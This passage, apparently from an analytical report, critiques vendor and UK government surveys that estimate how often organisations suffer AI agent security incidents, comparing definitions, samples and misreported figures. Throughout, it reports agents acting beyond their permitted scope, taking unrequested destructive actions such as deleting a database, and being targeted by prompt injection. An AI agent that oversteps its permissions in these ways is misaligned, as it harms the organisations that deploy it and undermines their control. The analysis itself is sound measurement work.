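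Others in the field were nearly as critical. A colleague at Microsoft had co-written a book that dismissed security surveys as too flawed to be useful evidence. In a reply to the paper, Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), that colleague argued for only "a small exception". Herley later co-wrote *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 11,953 Americans. The three researchers argued that crime reports to the government miss too many cases, so carefully designed surveys are also needed.

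### Incidents that firms miss

Firms can report only the incidents they notice. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but an agent that copies customer records to the wrong place could go undetected for months. Few organisations in ServiceNow's global sample can watch nearly all their agents in real time, so some of the managers who reported no incidents were probably wrong.

Biancotti tried to correct the Italian figures for attacks that firms had missed or hidden. The survey had also asked about a proposed trade deal between the EU and the United States that was constantly in the news. Firms that had never heard of it reported fewer cyber attacks, and Biancotti took this as a sign that they were also poor at spotting attacks. She replaced their "no" answers with estimates based on similar firms. She also assumed that every firm that had skipped the question was hiding an attack. These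 changes raised the estimated share of firms attacked from 30% to 45%.

The second assumption accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase overall and more than 90% of it among firms with at least 500 employees, whose rate rose from 35% to 63%. Some of those firms may not have known the answer. Biancotti also assumed that almost no firm reports an attack that never happened. That assumption is fairly safe when a central bank asks about attacks with real consequences, but less so when a security vendor asks about "incidents".

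Better monitoring can raise the figure. A firm that installs software to watch its agents will start to receive alerts, and some will lead to incident records that would not otherwise exist. A firm with no monitoring may have worse incidents and report none.

This makes it risky to judge security measures by comparing incident rates. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple comparisons can make firms that spend more on security look more likely to suffer a breach. Gandal and colleagues found the same pattern in the raw Israeli data, where firms with more security controls reported more incidents. They say this is mainly because firms often buy protection after an attack and because attractive targets protect themselves more.

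To get around the timing problem, the researchers compared firms that had fully implemented a government security directive, issued in 2017, well before the survey period, with firms that knew about it but had not. In this comparison the pattern reversed, and firms with more controls had fewer incidents. For the most exposed firms, the researchers estimate that adopting six basic measures, such as two-factor login and prompt updates, cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The method assumes that firms that followed the directive differed from the rest only in their controls. The firms that followed it may also have had more careful staff, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of the measures.

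ServiceNow's data could show whether firms that use agents are reporting too few incidents or too many. If organisations that can see nearly all their agents report more incidents than organisations that run similar numbers of agents but see fewer of them, the second group is probably missing some incidents.

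## Other company surveys of AI agent incidents

ServiceNow published its survey later than others on this subject. Since the autumn of 2025, more than a dozen other companies, nearly all of them sellers of security software, have published surveys about security incidents involving AI. Their results range from 20% to 98%.

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) found that 98% of organisations had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". The study was supported by Rubrik, which sells software for protecting and restoring data. At the low end, NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security* (2025) found that one in five organisations had suffered a security breach related to an agent. The two surveys took place within six months of each other. NeuralTrust sells protection for agents, so a commercial motive doesn't always produce a high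 number.

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, published an 88% figure for American and British firms on 4 February, before ServiceNow published its UK result. The two are easy to confuse. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), published in November, gives a new figure of 52%.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, ran two surveys and published them less than a week apart in April. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), sponsored by Token Security, found that 65% of organisations had had an agent incident. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), sponsored by Zenity, found that 47% had.

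A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, according to Global Security Mag. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports the security company Trellix's finding that 95% of firms had linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident, meaning one caused from within the firm. ITPro reported that nearly half of Salt Labs' respondents had seen an agent do something unintended or unauthorised.

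Other companies asked about AI in general. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) put the share of organisations affected at 58%. DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026) put it at 78% and was the source of July's reports that four in five organisations had been affected. The software company AvePoint reported 88.4%, according to *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026). BlackFog, another security vendor, reported that nearly half of UK and US firms had had data exposed through AI.

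| Sponsor | Fieldwork | Who answered | Where | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrik | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | 804 managers at firms with revenue of $500m or more, all running agents | 9 countries, including the UK | a disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% |
| Trellix | before mid-Oct 2026 | 600 security chiefs at firms with over 1,000 staff | Americas, Europe, Middle East, Asia-Pacific | an insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system, past year | 95% |
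| AvePoint | before July 2026 | 750 enterprise leaders | Americas, Europe, Middle East, Africa, Asia-Pacific | an AI-related security incident, past year | 88% |
| Gravitee | Dec 2025 | 750 technology managers at firms with 250 or more staff | US, UK | "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident, past year | 88% |
| DigiCert | May 2026 | 1,001 IT and security managers | US, UK, Australia | an AI-related incident or vulnerability | 78% |
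| Token Security | Jan 2026 | 418 IT and security staff | various | an agent-related incident, past year | 65% |
| Cequence | before Sept 2026 | 202 IT and security managers at organisations with 1,000 or more staff | North America, Europe, Middle East, Africa | an agent acting outside its intended scope, near misses included | 65% |
| Okta | March 2026 | 292 executives | 7 countries, including the UK | "AI-related security issues or close calls", past year | 58% |
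| Gravitee | Oct 2026 | 900 senior technology managers | US, UK | an agent-related security or privacy incident, past year | 52% |
| Zenity | Sept and Nov 2025 | 445 IT and security staff | various | a security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
| NeuralTrust | Aug–Sept 2025 | over 160 security leaders | worldwide | a security breach related to an agent | 20% |

*The words in quotation marks come from the survey questions. The other descriptions follow the sponsors' announcements or press reports, which may differ from what respondents read.*

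### What moves the number

Much of the difference between the surveys' results comes from what each question counted. Okta asked about "any AI-related security issues or close calls", so an executive could say yes because an employee had pasted a customer list into a chatbot. Okta introduces the result with a scenario in which an agent runs commands and moves files on employees' machines, and calls it "all too real" for many organisations, but there is no way to tell from the answers how many executives had anything like that in mind.

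DigiCert's 78% includes organisations that had only identified a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit. A company that found a flaw in its AI software would count even if it fixed the flaw the same day. A ServiceNow customer would also count if it read ServiceNow's October 2025 email about a flaw in ServiceNow's agent and found that it was affected. DigiCert reports the figure under a heading about security incidents but doesn't say how many respondents had one.

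A severity threshold can lower the figure considerably, but only if respondents know how severe an incident must be to count. Sprinto, a compliance software company, found that nearly one organisation in three had suffered a "major" AI-related security incident in the past year, according to Business Today (2026). AvePoint's 88% also covers AI-related incidents in the past year, but without the word "major". The samples differ too, so the word may not explain the whole gap. Rubrik's survey specified "disruptive" incidents, which clearly did not lower its figure much, since 98% of respondents still qualified.

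The choice of respondents also affects the results. Rubrik surveyed only people at companies with agents in live use and at least $500 million in revenue. EMA also accepted organisations that were still evaluating agents, and 49% of its respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, according to TechInformed. NeuralTrust did its fieldwork earliest, when most firms presumably had fewer agents than they do now.

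Trellix's 95% is less alarming than it looks, because 587 of the 600 companies had some kind of insider incident, and a company needed only one involving an autonomous system to be counted. Among those 587, such systems accounted for 28% of incidents on average, compared with 43% for careless or accidental actions by people and 29% for deliberate abuse. Most of the companies (78%) also define insider risk to include agents, so they would count an agent's mistake as an insider incident. Help Net Security also points out that the 95% doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

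### How near misses more than double a figure

EMA's survey for Cequence is the most useful of the group because it separates harm from near misses. Respondents fell into four groups:

- 29% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, with a measurable impact on the organisation.
- 36% had caught a near miss before it did material harm.
- Just over a third knew of no such action.
- 1% were unsure.

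The 65% in the headlines includes near misses. Without them, the figure from the same survey is 29%, so counting them more than doubles the result.

Because the shares add up in this way, each organisation appears only once. An organisation that had both a costly failure and several near misses was presumably counted in the 29%, so the share that had near misses is higher than 36%. Moving a firm from one group to the other doesn't change the 65% total.

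If ServiceNow's 88% had the same mix as EMA's survey, about 39% of its UK respondents would have had a harmful incident and 49% only a near miss. This shows how much the definition matters, but it is a poor estimate of the real split. EMA asked about agents exceeding their scope, which might not cover a thief using an agent's stolen key. ServiceNow may have counted both kinds of incident, along with policy violations that fit neither of EMA's groups.

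EMA's 29% is also imprecise. The answer option listed data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences as examples, and TechInformed notes that the report doesn't break the impacts down by type or severity, so an hour's outage on an internal system counts the same as a stolen customer database. With 202 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The published results don't include a time limit, so some of these events may be more than a year old.

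In the Token Security survey, 65% of organisations had an agent incident. Of those, 61% reported data exposure and 43% operational disruption, according to The Paypers. About 40% of all respondents therefore had an incident that exposed data, well above EMA's 29% for all kinds of impact combined. The comparison is rough, and the word "exposure" may explain some of the difference, because it can mean that strangers downloaded a file or only that they could have.

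Respondents to NeuralTrust's survey reported the largest losses from breaches. Among affected organisations, 40% estimated the cost at between $1 million and $10 million, and 13% expected it to exceed $10 million. But only about 32 organisations were affected, one in five of some 160 respondents, so the 13% represents about four organisations.

### Why Gravitee's figure fell from 88% to 52%

Opinion Matters carried out both of Gravitee's surveys, ten months apart, with two American respondents for every British one. The 36-point fall between them needs an explanation, and Gravitee hasn't offered one. Its November announcement compares several results with those from an April wave of the survey but doesn't mention the earlier 88%.

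The wording is the most likely cause. The December question, quoted in CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), covered incidents that organisations had "experienced or suspected". A security manager who investigated a strange entry in an agent's log and never found out what had happened could properly answer yes. The November announcement says only that 52% had an incident and doesn't print the question. Gravitee may have dropped "suspected" from the question or only from the announcement.

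If the dropped word explains the whole fall, about 41% of the firms behind the original 88% had only suspected an incident. Gravitee's examples of what agents had done were also broad. They include exposed data and deleted databases, but also agents that "acted on outdated or incomplete information", which many companies would treat as a quality problem.

The sample also changed, but that could not account for the drop. The December survey covered technology managers at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees. The October survey covered six sectors, including government. If the rate among firms had stayed at 88% and no public body had reported an incident, public bodies would have to make up 41% of the October sample to bring the overall rate down to 52%. The rate also fell within sectors covered by both surveys. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare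 firms* (2026) gives December rates of 88.7% for financial services and more than 90% for healthcare. By October, these were 66% and 63%.

Incidents might really have become rarer, since the two one-year periods overlap by only about two months. But the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% in April to 16% in October, which should push the incident rate up, while the share of agents that organisations monitor and secure rose only from 56% to 57%. For incidents to have become rarer anyway, agents would have had to become much safer with hardly any change in how firms supervised them. Better models could have helped, but probably not by that much.

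In the October survey, 58% of respondents said they had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, but only 52% reported an agent-related incident in the past year. At least 6% of respondents therefore reported revoking access but no agent-related incident in that year. Some may have been thinking of an older incident, or of one in which they cut off an agent as a precaution. Others may have answered inconsistently.

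Gravitee also described its December result in stronger terms over time. In February, the company wrote that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an incident. By March, it was citing the same survey as evidence that more than 80% of organisations in every major industry "admit to AI-related data leaks", although reporting a suspected security incident is not the same as admitting to a leak.

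### Two surveys by one organisation

The difference between the Cloud Security Alliance's two results, 47% and 65%, is unlikely to be due to chance. Both surveys had more than 400 respondents, and random samples of that size would rarely differ by 18 points if the underlying rates were the same. The Alliance conducted both surveys online among IT and security staff at organisations of various sizes.

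The fieldwork for Token Security's survey took place in January 2026, two to four months after Zenity's. Companies were adding agents quickly, so some of the gap may be a real increase. The surveys also had different sponsors. Zenity paid for its survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's researchers, who did the analysis themselves. A different co-author can easily lead to a different question about incidents, or different questions leading up to it.

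In Zenity's survey, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, while 8% said this never happened. Zenity's announcement doesn't include answers from the other 39%, who may have been unsure. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, counted everyone outside the 8% when he described such violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations". The actual share could be anywhere from 53%, if none of the 39% had a violation, to 92%, if all of them did.

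More organisations in that survey had seen an agent exceed its permissions (53%) than had experienced an agent-related security incident (47%). So some managers don't count exceeding permissions as an incident, although it would have counted as one in EMA's survey.

### Where "one company in eight" comes from

HiddenLayer (2026), an AI security company, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and reported that one in eight AI breaches involved agents. This finding is sometimes misreported as one in eight companies having had an AI breach linked to agents. The website Secure IoT Office makes this mistake and also wrongly attributes the figure to a study by the security company Darktrace.

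Adding a single word can cause the mistake. Business Journal Daily ran a sentence nearly identical to HiddenLayer's but added "companies" after "1 in 8", which made it ungrammatical. The Secure IoT Office version is grammatical but no longer has the original meaning. It also credits Darktrace with another HiddenLayer finding, that 76% of organisations see shadow AI as a definite or probable problem, up from 61% a year earlier.

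The difference matters because most companies may have had no AI breach at all. If 40 out of 100 companies had one breach each and five of those breaches involved agents, one breach in eight would involve an agent, but only 5% of the companies would have had such a breach. HiddenLayer's announcement doesn't give the share of organisations that had a breach, but it says 31% didn't know whether they had one, so at most 69% could have reported one. At one breach per organisation, no more than about 9% of organisations would have had a breach involving an agent.

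HiddenLayer's figure is a tenth of ServiceNow's. HiddenLayer published its survey in March, seven months before ServiceNow, and a "breach" is narrower than an "incident". HiddenLayer also said agents were in the early stages of deployment, whereas most of ServiceNow's UK respondents work for firms that use agents heavily.

### Whether agreement among vendors counts as confirmation

ServiceNow, Gravitee and AvePoint reported similar figures (88%, 88% and 88.4%), but they measured different things, so the figures don't confirm each other. AvePoint counted incidents involving any AI, Gravitee included suspected incidents, and ServiceNow hasn't published its definition.

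Gravitee's firms also had fewer agents, an average of 37 each according to CSO Online, while 89% of ServiceNow's UK respondents had at least 100. If each agent carried enough yearly risk to give firms with 500 agents an incident rate of 88%, firms with 37 agents would have a rate of only about 14%. For Gravitee's firms to reach 88%, each agent would have to be about 13 times as risky. The two surveys more likely used different definitions and got the same figure by coincidence.

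The vendors' surveys agree much less on other questions than on incident rates. In the Token Security survey, 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents in the past year, compared with 29% in ServiceNow's global sample. EMA found that 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while Gravitee found that only 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Differences in wording again explain some of this, since ServiceNow counted only unregistered agents in live systems, and a firm can block one action without revoking all of an agent's access.

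Even close agreement between the surveys would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the sponsors have similar commercial interests and their findings tend to match what they sell. Rubrik sells a tool for undoing agents' mistakes, and its study found that only 30% of organisations have robust, fully tested ways to do so. Okta sells identity management and found that only 34% of organisations always apply the same security controls to agents as to staff. DigiCert, whose products give machines verifiable identities, concluded that "every bot needs a badge". EMA found that only 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation at the moment it acts, a check that Cequence's software performs.

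This can happen without any of these companies inventing anything. A company that makes rollback software asks about rollback because that is what it works on. Rory Blundell, the chief executive of Gravitee, told CSO Online that Gravitee's research started from the hypothesis that businesses hadn't caught up on governing agents, and that the results validated it. A sponsor can also leave a disappointing survey unpublished.

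Recruitment is another possible source of shared error. The sponsors used different fieldwork companies, but these often buy respondents from the same panels, and the announcements don't name any panel suppliers. The pool of suitable respondents is also small, since the UK has only about 8,250 businesses with 250 or more employees, according to the government estimate that Gravitee used. Gravitee's two surveys had 550 British respondents between them, or one for every 15 such businesses, and some British managers have probably answered several of these surveys. If managers with incidents to report are keener to take part, every survey that draws on them will overstate the incident rate, and adding more surveys won't correct it.

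There are also reasons not to dismiss all of these surveys. Okta describes its survey as double-blinded, which normally means that respondents didn't know who was paying. Zenity published 47% when a higher figure would have suited it better, and Gravitee published 52% after earlier publishing 88%. Even with stricter questions, many organisations reported some form of harm or serious event: 20% in NeuralTrust's survey, 29% in EMA's, nearly a third in Sprinto's and about 40% in Token Security's. All four sponsors sell related products, and eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* warns that DigiCert's results are self-reported and not independently verified, which is equally true of these four surveys. Still, their figures are a better starting point than 88% for estimating harmful incidents.

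The surveys are strongest as evidence of what security managers think is happening in their own organisations. Hundreds of managers, answering differently worded questions, have reported agents that exposed data or exceeded their permissions. These reports are more trustworthy than reports that no incident occurred. In EMA's survey, only 1% were unsure whether an agent had ever acted out of scope, although 47% had no automated, central list of their agents and 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Many of those who said no agent had acted out of scope therefore had no good way of knowing.

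Okta's survey, which also included 492 employees, shows the same lack of visibility in Britain. In the UK, 96% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation was using, the highest share of any country, but 55% of employees admitted using unapproved tools.

Managers also keep some of what they know from outsiders. In HiddenLayer's survey, 85% supported mandatory disclosure of breaches, but 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of a backlash. An anonymous questionnaire may pick up incidents that never reach a regulator or a newspaper.

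## UK official statistics and records of investigated breaches

The UK government, which does not sell security software, runs a yearly survey of security incidents. The latest edition is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research firm Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses for it between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone.

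Ipsos drew a random probability sample of businesses from a commercial database, then weighted the answers to match the country's employers by size, sector and region. The margin of error is up to 2.6 percentage points for businesses as a whole. The survey leaves out sole traders, public bodies and businesses with no IT or online presence. The UK's statistics regulator, the OSR, reviewed it in March 2026. According to DSIT, the OSR's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the statistics clear and insightful.

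Only 155 of the businesses were large (250 or more employees). ServiceNow's UK sample may have been no bigger, so the government survey's main advantage is that Ipsos selected firms at random. Firms could still decline to take part, and DSIT warns in the survey's technical report that those with a serious incident may be less inclined to participate, though it has no direct evidence of this. ServiceNow's survey may instead have attracted managers with incidents to report, so the government survey could understate the share of firms with incidents while ServiceNow's overstates it.

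The technical report also explains why many other cyber security surveys represent UK businesses poorly. They focus on larger organisations with specialist staff, cover several countries and so have few UK respondents, or use online-only or partly representative samples. ServiceNow's survey has at least the first two features. The government's own surveys from 2012 to 2015 used a self-selecting online sample weighted towards large businesses, and DSIT says not to compare those results with the current series.

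### What the government counts as a breach or attack

The survey's broad definition includes accidents, deliberate attacks, and attempts that the firm's defences stopped. For example, a fraudulent email that an employee spots and deletes can count.

Even so, only 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The rate was 42% for businesses with fewer than 10 employees, 65% for those with 50 to 249 and 69% for large ones. The survey included 155 large businesses, so the margin of error on the 69% is at least 7 points, too small to explain the gap to ServiceNow's 88%. But ServiceNow's respondents mostly worked for bigger companies and probably answered several months later.

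The same survey also shows how quickly a figure falls as the definition tightens.

| What counts | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| any breach or attack, including blocked attempts | 43% | 69% |
| at least one cyber crime | 19% | 48% |
| a breach or attack with a negative outcome, such as lost money, data or access | about 8% | about 13% |
| at least one cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | – |

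*The figures for negative outcomes apply the overall rate among affected businesses, 19%, to each group. The survey found no difference in this rate by size. A dash means that the main report gives no figure.*

For the cyber crime figures, Ipsos tried to exclude attacks that software had stopped, as well as accidents. It counted a phishing message only if an employee had engaged with it or the sender had clearly targeted the business. These rules would exclude an agent that deleted a database without being told to, since nobody committed a crime.

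If ServiceNow's incidents led to a negative outcome as often as those in the government survey, about 17% of its UK respondents would have had a harmful one. That estimate may be too low, because 51% of the affected businesses in the government survey had experienced only phishing, and most phishing emails fail. An agent already has access to the firm's systems, so an incident involving one is more likely to cause harm than a phishing email is. But if ServiceNow's respondents also counted blocked attempts, 17% could be about right.

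Most breaches in the survey were also cheap. The median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach or attack was £0 overall and £30 for medium and large businesses combined. Among those larger businesses, the costliest 5% of cases cost £10,000 or more. DSIT calls these "perceived" costs because few businesses track them properly, and it warns that a survey of this size can miss rare, very expensive incidents.

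### Where an agent incident would appear in the survey

The latest edition has two new questions about AI, one on its use and one on security precautions. Overall, 21% of businesses and 45% of large ones had adopted some AI tools. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for managing its risks and 31% had no plans to introduce any.

Neither question is about incidents, and the list of breach types has no category for AI or agents. A firm that had an agent incident would have to put it under another heading or leave it out:

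- **Stolen agent credentials** would probably count as unauthorised access by people outside the organisation, which 3% of large businesses reported.
- **An employee misusing an agent's permissions** would fit unauthorised access by staff, which includes accidental access. The figure for large businesses was 6%.
- **A harmful action that nobody asked for** has no obvious place except "other", at 7%.
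- **Prompt injection by email** might go under phishing, at 63%, although the survey defines phishing as fraudulent emails or websites that reach staff.

The first three categories add up to at most 16%, and less if some firms reported more than one. Even if all of those cases had involved an agent, the rate would still be far below 88%. Any agent incident recorded as phishing would be impossible to identify. Some managers may also not consider an agent exceeding its permissions a "breach or attack", so the survey could miss much of what ServiceNow counted.

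Many British businesses have little AI that could cause such an incident. One small utilities or production firm told the government's interviewers that its only AI was a heavily restricted chatbot on its website.

### How many UK businesses use AI and agents

Four official surveys give different answers, partly because they cover different businesses and took place at different times.

| Source | Fieldwork | Businesses covered | Use AI | Large businesses that use AI | Nearest measure of agents |
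|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's AI adoption research | Feb–May 2025 | 5 or more employees | 16% | 36% | 7% of AI users have "agentic AI" |
| Cyber security breaches survey | Aug–Dec 2025 | businesses with employees | 21% | 45% | none |
| UK Business Data Survey | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | those handling digital data, including sole traders | 41% | 82% | 5% of AI users have automated decision-making |
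| Office for National Statistics | June 2026 | 10 or more employees | 35% | 49% | none |

DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, based on 3,500 telephone interviews, is the only direct measure of agent use. It found that 7% of businesses using AI had agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses covered. This figure is old for such a fast-moving technology, and more than half of the firms using agents had started within the previous year.

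It is also shaky, partly because the survey's definition of agentic AI includes driverless vehicles and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed office routines, often without an AI model. In follow-up interviews, few people had heard of agentic AI, and very few could define it. The interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, so the survey could not detect agents that staff used without permission.

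Early tests of this survey also provide some evidence that a survey's subject affects who thinks it worth answering. The introduction originally mentioned AI, and some people felt that the survey wasn't relevant because their business didn't use it. After the researchers rewrote the introduction to focus on technology in general, more people seemed to find the survey relevant. An invitation to a survey about agent security could similarly put off firms that don't use agents.

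DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that only 5% of businesses using AI had tools that make decisions without human involvement, rising to 8% of large businesses. This category only partly overlaps with agents. An automated credit check makes decisions but isn't usually considered an agent, while an agent that waits for a manager's approval might not count as automated decision-making. The survey also found that 57% of large businesses using AI had AI tools built into their existing systems, such as Microsoft Copilot in office software. Agents need that kind of connection to act, but many tools that have one only draft text.

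The most recent figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) show that AI use among businesses with 10 or more employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Only 18% used large language models, the technology behind most agents. Of the businesses using AI, only 10% said they used it extensively, and 9% of the large ones did. Large businesses were much more likely to be unsure about their AI use, as one would expect when thousands of employees can each start using a new tool.

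Surveys of executives produce higher figures for AI use. The ONS cites research in which 71% of UK firms reported using at least one AI technology. It explains that senior executives tend to count any use across the firm, while lower estimates measure direct use by workers or particular departments. Surveys that include more large firms also produce higher figures. ServiceNow likewise surveyed senior managers at large organisations.

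### Whether 88% could hold for UK businesses in general

The 88% figure could not describe all UK businesses with employees on any reasonable reading of the official figures. DSIT uses an estimate of about 1.42 million such businesses. If 88% of them had experienced an agent incident, that would be about 1.25 million, roughly twice the 612,000 that DSIT estimates had any kind of breach or attack. Firms miss some incidents, and agents have spread since DSIT's survey, but those factors seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 600,000 businesses.

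The ONS figures on AI use lead to the same conclusion. A firm can't have an incident involving its own agent unless somebody there uses one. In the ONS figures, 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees used some form of AI, which could be just an image generator. Even if all of them had an agent incident, about 82% of the businesses that reported no AI use would also need to have had one to reach 88%.

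Some businesses that report no AI use could still have had an AI agent security incident. An employee may use an agent without telling anyone, and 55% of employees told ONS that they used AI for work or education. Another organisation's agent may also attack a firm that has none. Both things happen, but the official figures give no evidence that they happen each year to four out of five of the businesses that report no AI use.

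The 88% is also too high for large UK businesses as a group. The ONS puts AI use among them at 49%. Even if all of those businesses had had an agent incident, about three-quarters of the large businesses without AI would also need to have had one to reach 88%. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* gives the highest official estimate, which implies that about 79% of all large businesses use AI, once those that handle no digital data are included. On that estimate, more than two in five of the large businesses without AI would still need to have had an incident.

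The share of ordinary businesses that had an incident would probably be below 10%. If a third of AI-using businesses with 10 or more employees now had agents, and 88% of those had an incident, that would be about 10% of all businesses of that size. This assumes that a firm with two or three agents is as likely to have an incident as one with hundreds, which is very unlikely.

### How many UK firms resemble ServiceNow's respondents

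Of the UK's 1.42 million employers, 81% have fewer than 10 employees and 16% have between 10 and 49, which leaves about 3% that are medium or large. About 8,250 employers, or 0.6%, have 250 or more employees, according to the government estimate that Gravitee used for its survey.

ServiceNow set a higher threshold for almost all of its respondents. A company with 250 employees would need revenue of $1 million per employee to reach $250 million, which is possible for a commodity trader but not for a typical hotel group or care provider. A few small companies with very high revenue would also qualify, but 8,250 is probably a high estimate of how many UK companies match on size.

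Matching companies on their use of agents reduces the number further. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* figures suggest that about 45% of large businesses, or about 3,700, have AI tools built into their systems. The ONS figures suggest that about 4%, or some 360, use AI extensively. Neither measure is equivalent to running 100 agents, which 89% of ServiceNow's UK respondents did. The number of UK companies resembling ServiceNow's respondents is therefore likely to be in the hundreds or low thousands, or less than 0.3% of employers.

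These companies employ many people and hold data on millions of customers, so an 88% incident rate among them would be worth knowing about, but it would involve at most a few thousand companies.

### IBM's study of organisations with a breach

IBM, which sells security software and services, studies only organisations that have had a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts the study and examined 602 organisations worldwide for the 2026 edition, all with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes the data as coming from real-life breaches and collected in this way for 21 years.

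The study covers only organisations that had a breach, so it shows what breaches tend to involve but not how common they are. This year's results include two figures about AI that are easily confused with each other.

The first concerns attackers who used AI. In the UK, 22% of organisations reported an AI-generated attack. Globally, one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, 56% more than a year earlier, according to IBM (2026). The most common type was deepfake impersonation, at 45%, followed by malware made with AI and phishing campaigns. In a typical case, a criminal clones a director's voice and rings the finance department. This can work even if the victim uses no AI, so the 22% figure doesn't measure how often firms' own agents cause problems.

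The second figure is closer to ServiceNow's subject. More than 20% of organisations worldwide reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% of 600 organisations in the 2025 edition, as reported in American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. Some of the increase is probably because more firms now have AI systems to attack. The IBM release has no UK figure for this and doesn't separate agents from chatbots and other AI applications.

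The two most common causes, at 27% each, were a badly configured cloud service and a compromised application, plug-in or API (a connection that lets one program give instructions to another). Agents act through such connections, so some of these breaches may have involved agents. But 27% of 20% is only about 5% of the organisations in the study, which included only organisations that had suffered a breach.

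The 20% would not include cases where an agent caused damage without being targeted by an attacker, such as the nine-second database deletion. The figure is therefore both too broad and too narrow to measure agent incidents.

IBM also found that half of the organisations with a breach were using AI agents to hunt for threats, according to TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* (2026).

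Some press coverage turned a share of breaches into a share of firms, as happened with HiddenLayer's one in eight. ITPro's *One-in-five breaches are now AI-related, IBM warns* reported that 22% of UK firms had experienced an AI-related breach in the past year. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* gives the correct basis for the global figure, which is organisations that experienced a malicious attack. If about 13% of large UK businesses had a harmful breach, as the government survey suggests, and 22% of those breaches involved attackers' AI, about 3% of large businesses would have been affected, rather than 22%. ITPro also reported 29,870 as the number of breaches, when it is the number of records breached. The study covered 602 organisations, so ITPro's figure would mean about 50 breaches each.

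The average UK breach in the study cost £3.13 million, while the median business in the government survey lost nothing. Both figures can be right, because the study selects serious breaches and the survey includes every suspicious email that somebody noticed.

Two other well-known annual reports also start from investigated cases. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from Verizon's own investigators and outside contributors. It calls a case a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised, and an incident if a system or data was compromised in some other way. By that standard, the nine-second deletion was an incident, not a breach. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, bases *M-Trends* on the intrusions it investigates, so a firm that quietly repaired an agent's mistake would not appear in its cases, even if the mistake was expensive.

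### Why containment times differ so much

ServiceNow, the government survey and IBM measured different things when they timed incidents. ServiceNow reported that 36% of UK organisations with an incident contained it in under 24 hours. In the government survey, 87% of affected businesses got back to normal within a day. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts the average breach lifecycle in IBM's study at 247 days.

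| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | not published | containment | 36% in under 24 hours |
| Cyber security breaches survey | when the firm identifies the breach | normal operations resume | 87% in under 24 hours |
| IBM | when the breach begins | containment | 247 days on average |

Suppose a thief steals an agent's key on 1 March and uses it to copy customer records. The firm notices on 30 September and cancels the key within the hour. By IBM's measure, the breach lasted 213 days. In the government survey, the firm could say that it took no time to get back to normal, because its operations never stopped. Either answer could fit ServiceNow's question. Mandiant's main measure, dwell time, would also give 213 days, but it ends when the intruder is detected and so excludes containment.

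The incidents also differ in severity. In the government survey, 72% of affected businesses needed no time to recover, which is plausible because their most disruptive incident of the year was usually a phishing email. IBM's study covers only actual breaches, and a few that went unnoticed for years can raise an average.

In ServiceNow's survey, only 36% reported containment within a day. If most respondents had been thinking of near misses, the share should have been far higher, because a blocked attack is contained as soon as the safeguard works. The low figure suggests that many had something more persistent in mind, which could have been a real compromise or an agent that kept unauthorised access for weeks without doing any damage. However, some managers may have counted the time until their team closed the ticket. The result is therefore evidence that most of the incidents behind the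 88% were not blocked attacks, but many could still have been policy violations.

### What regulators can count

Counts of breaches reported to the authorities are incomplete. DSIT found that 40% of businesses that identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation. The 72-hour reporting rule enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office covers only personal data, so it doesn't require a firm to report an agent that sent false orders to a supplier.

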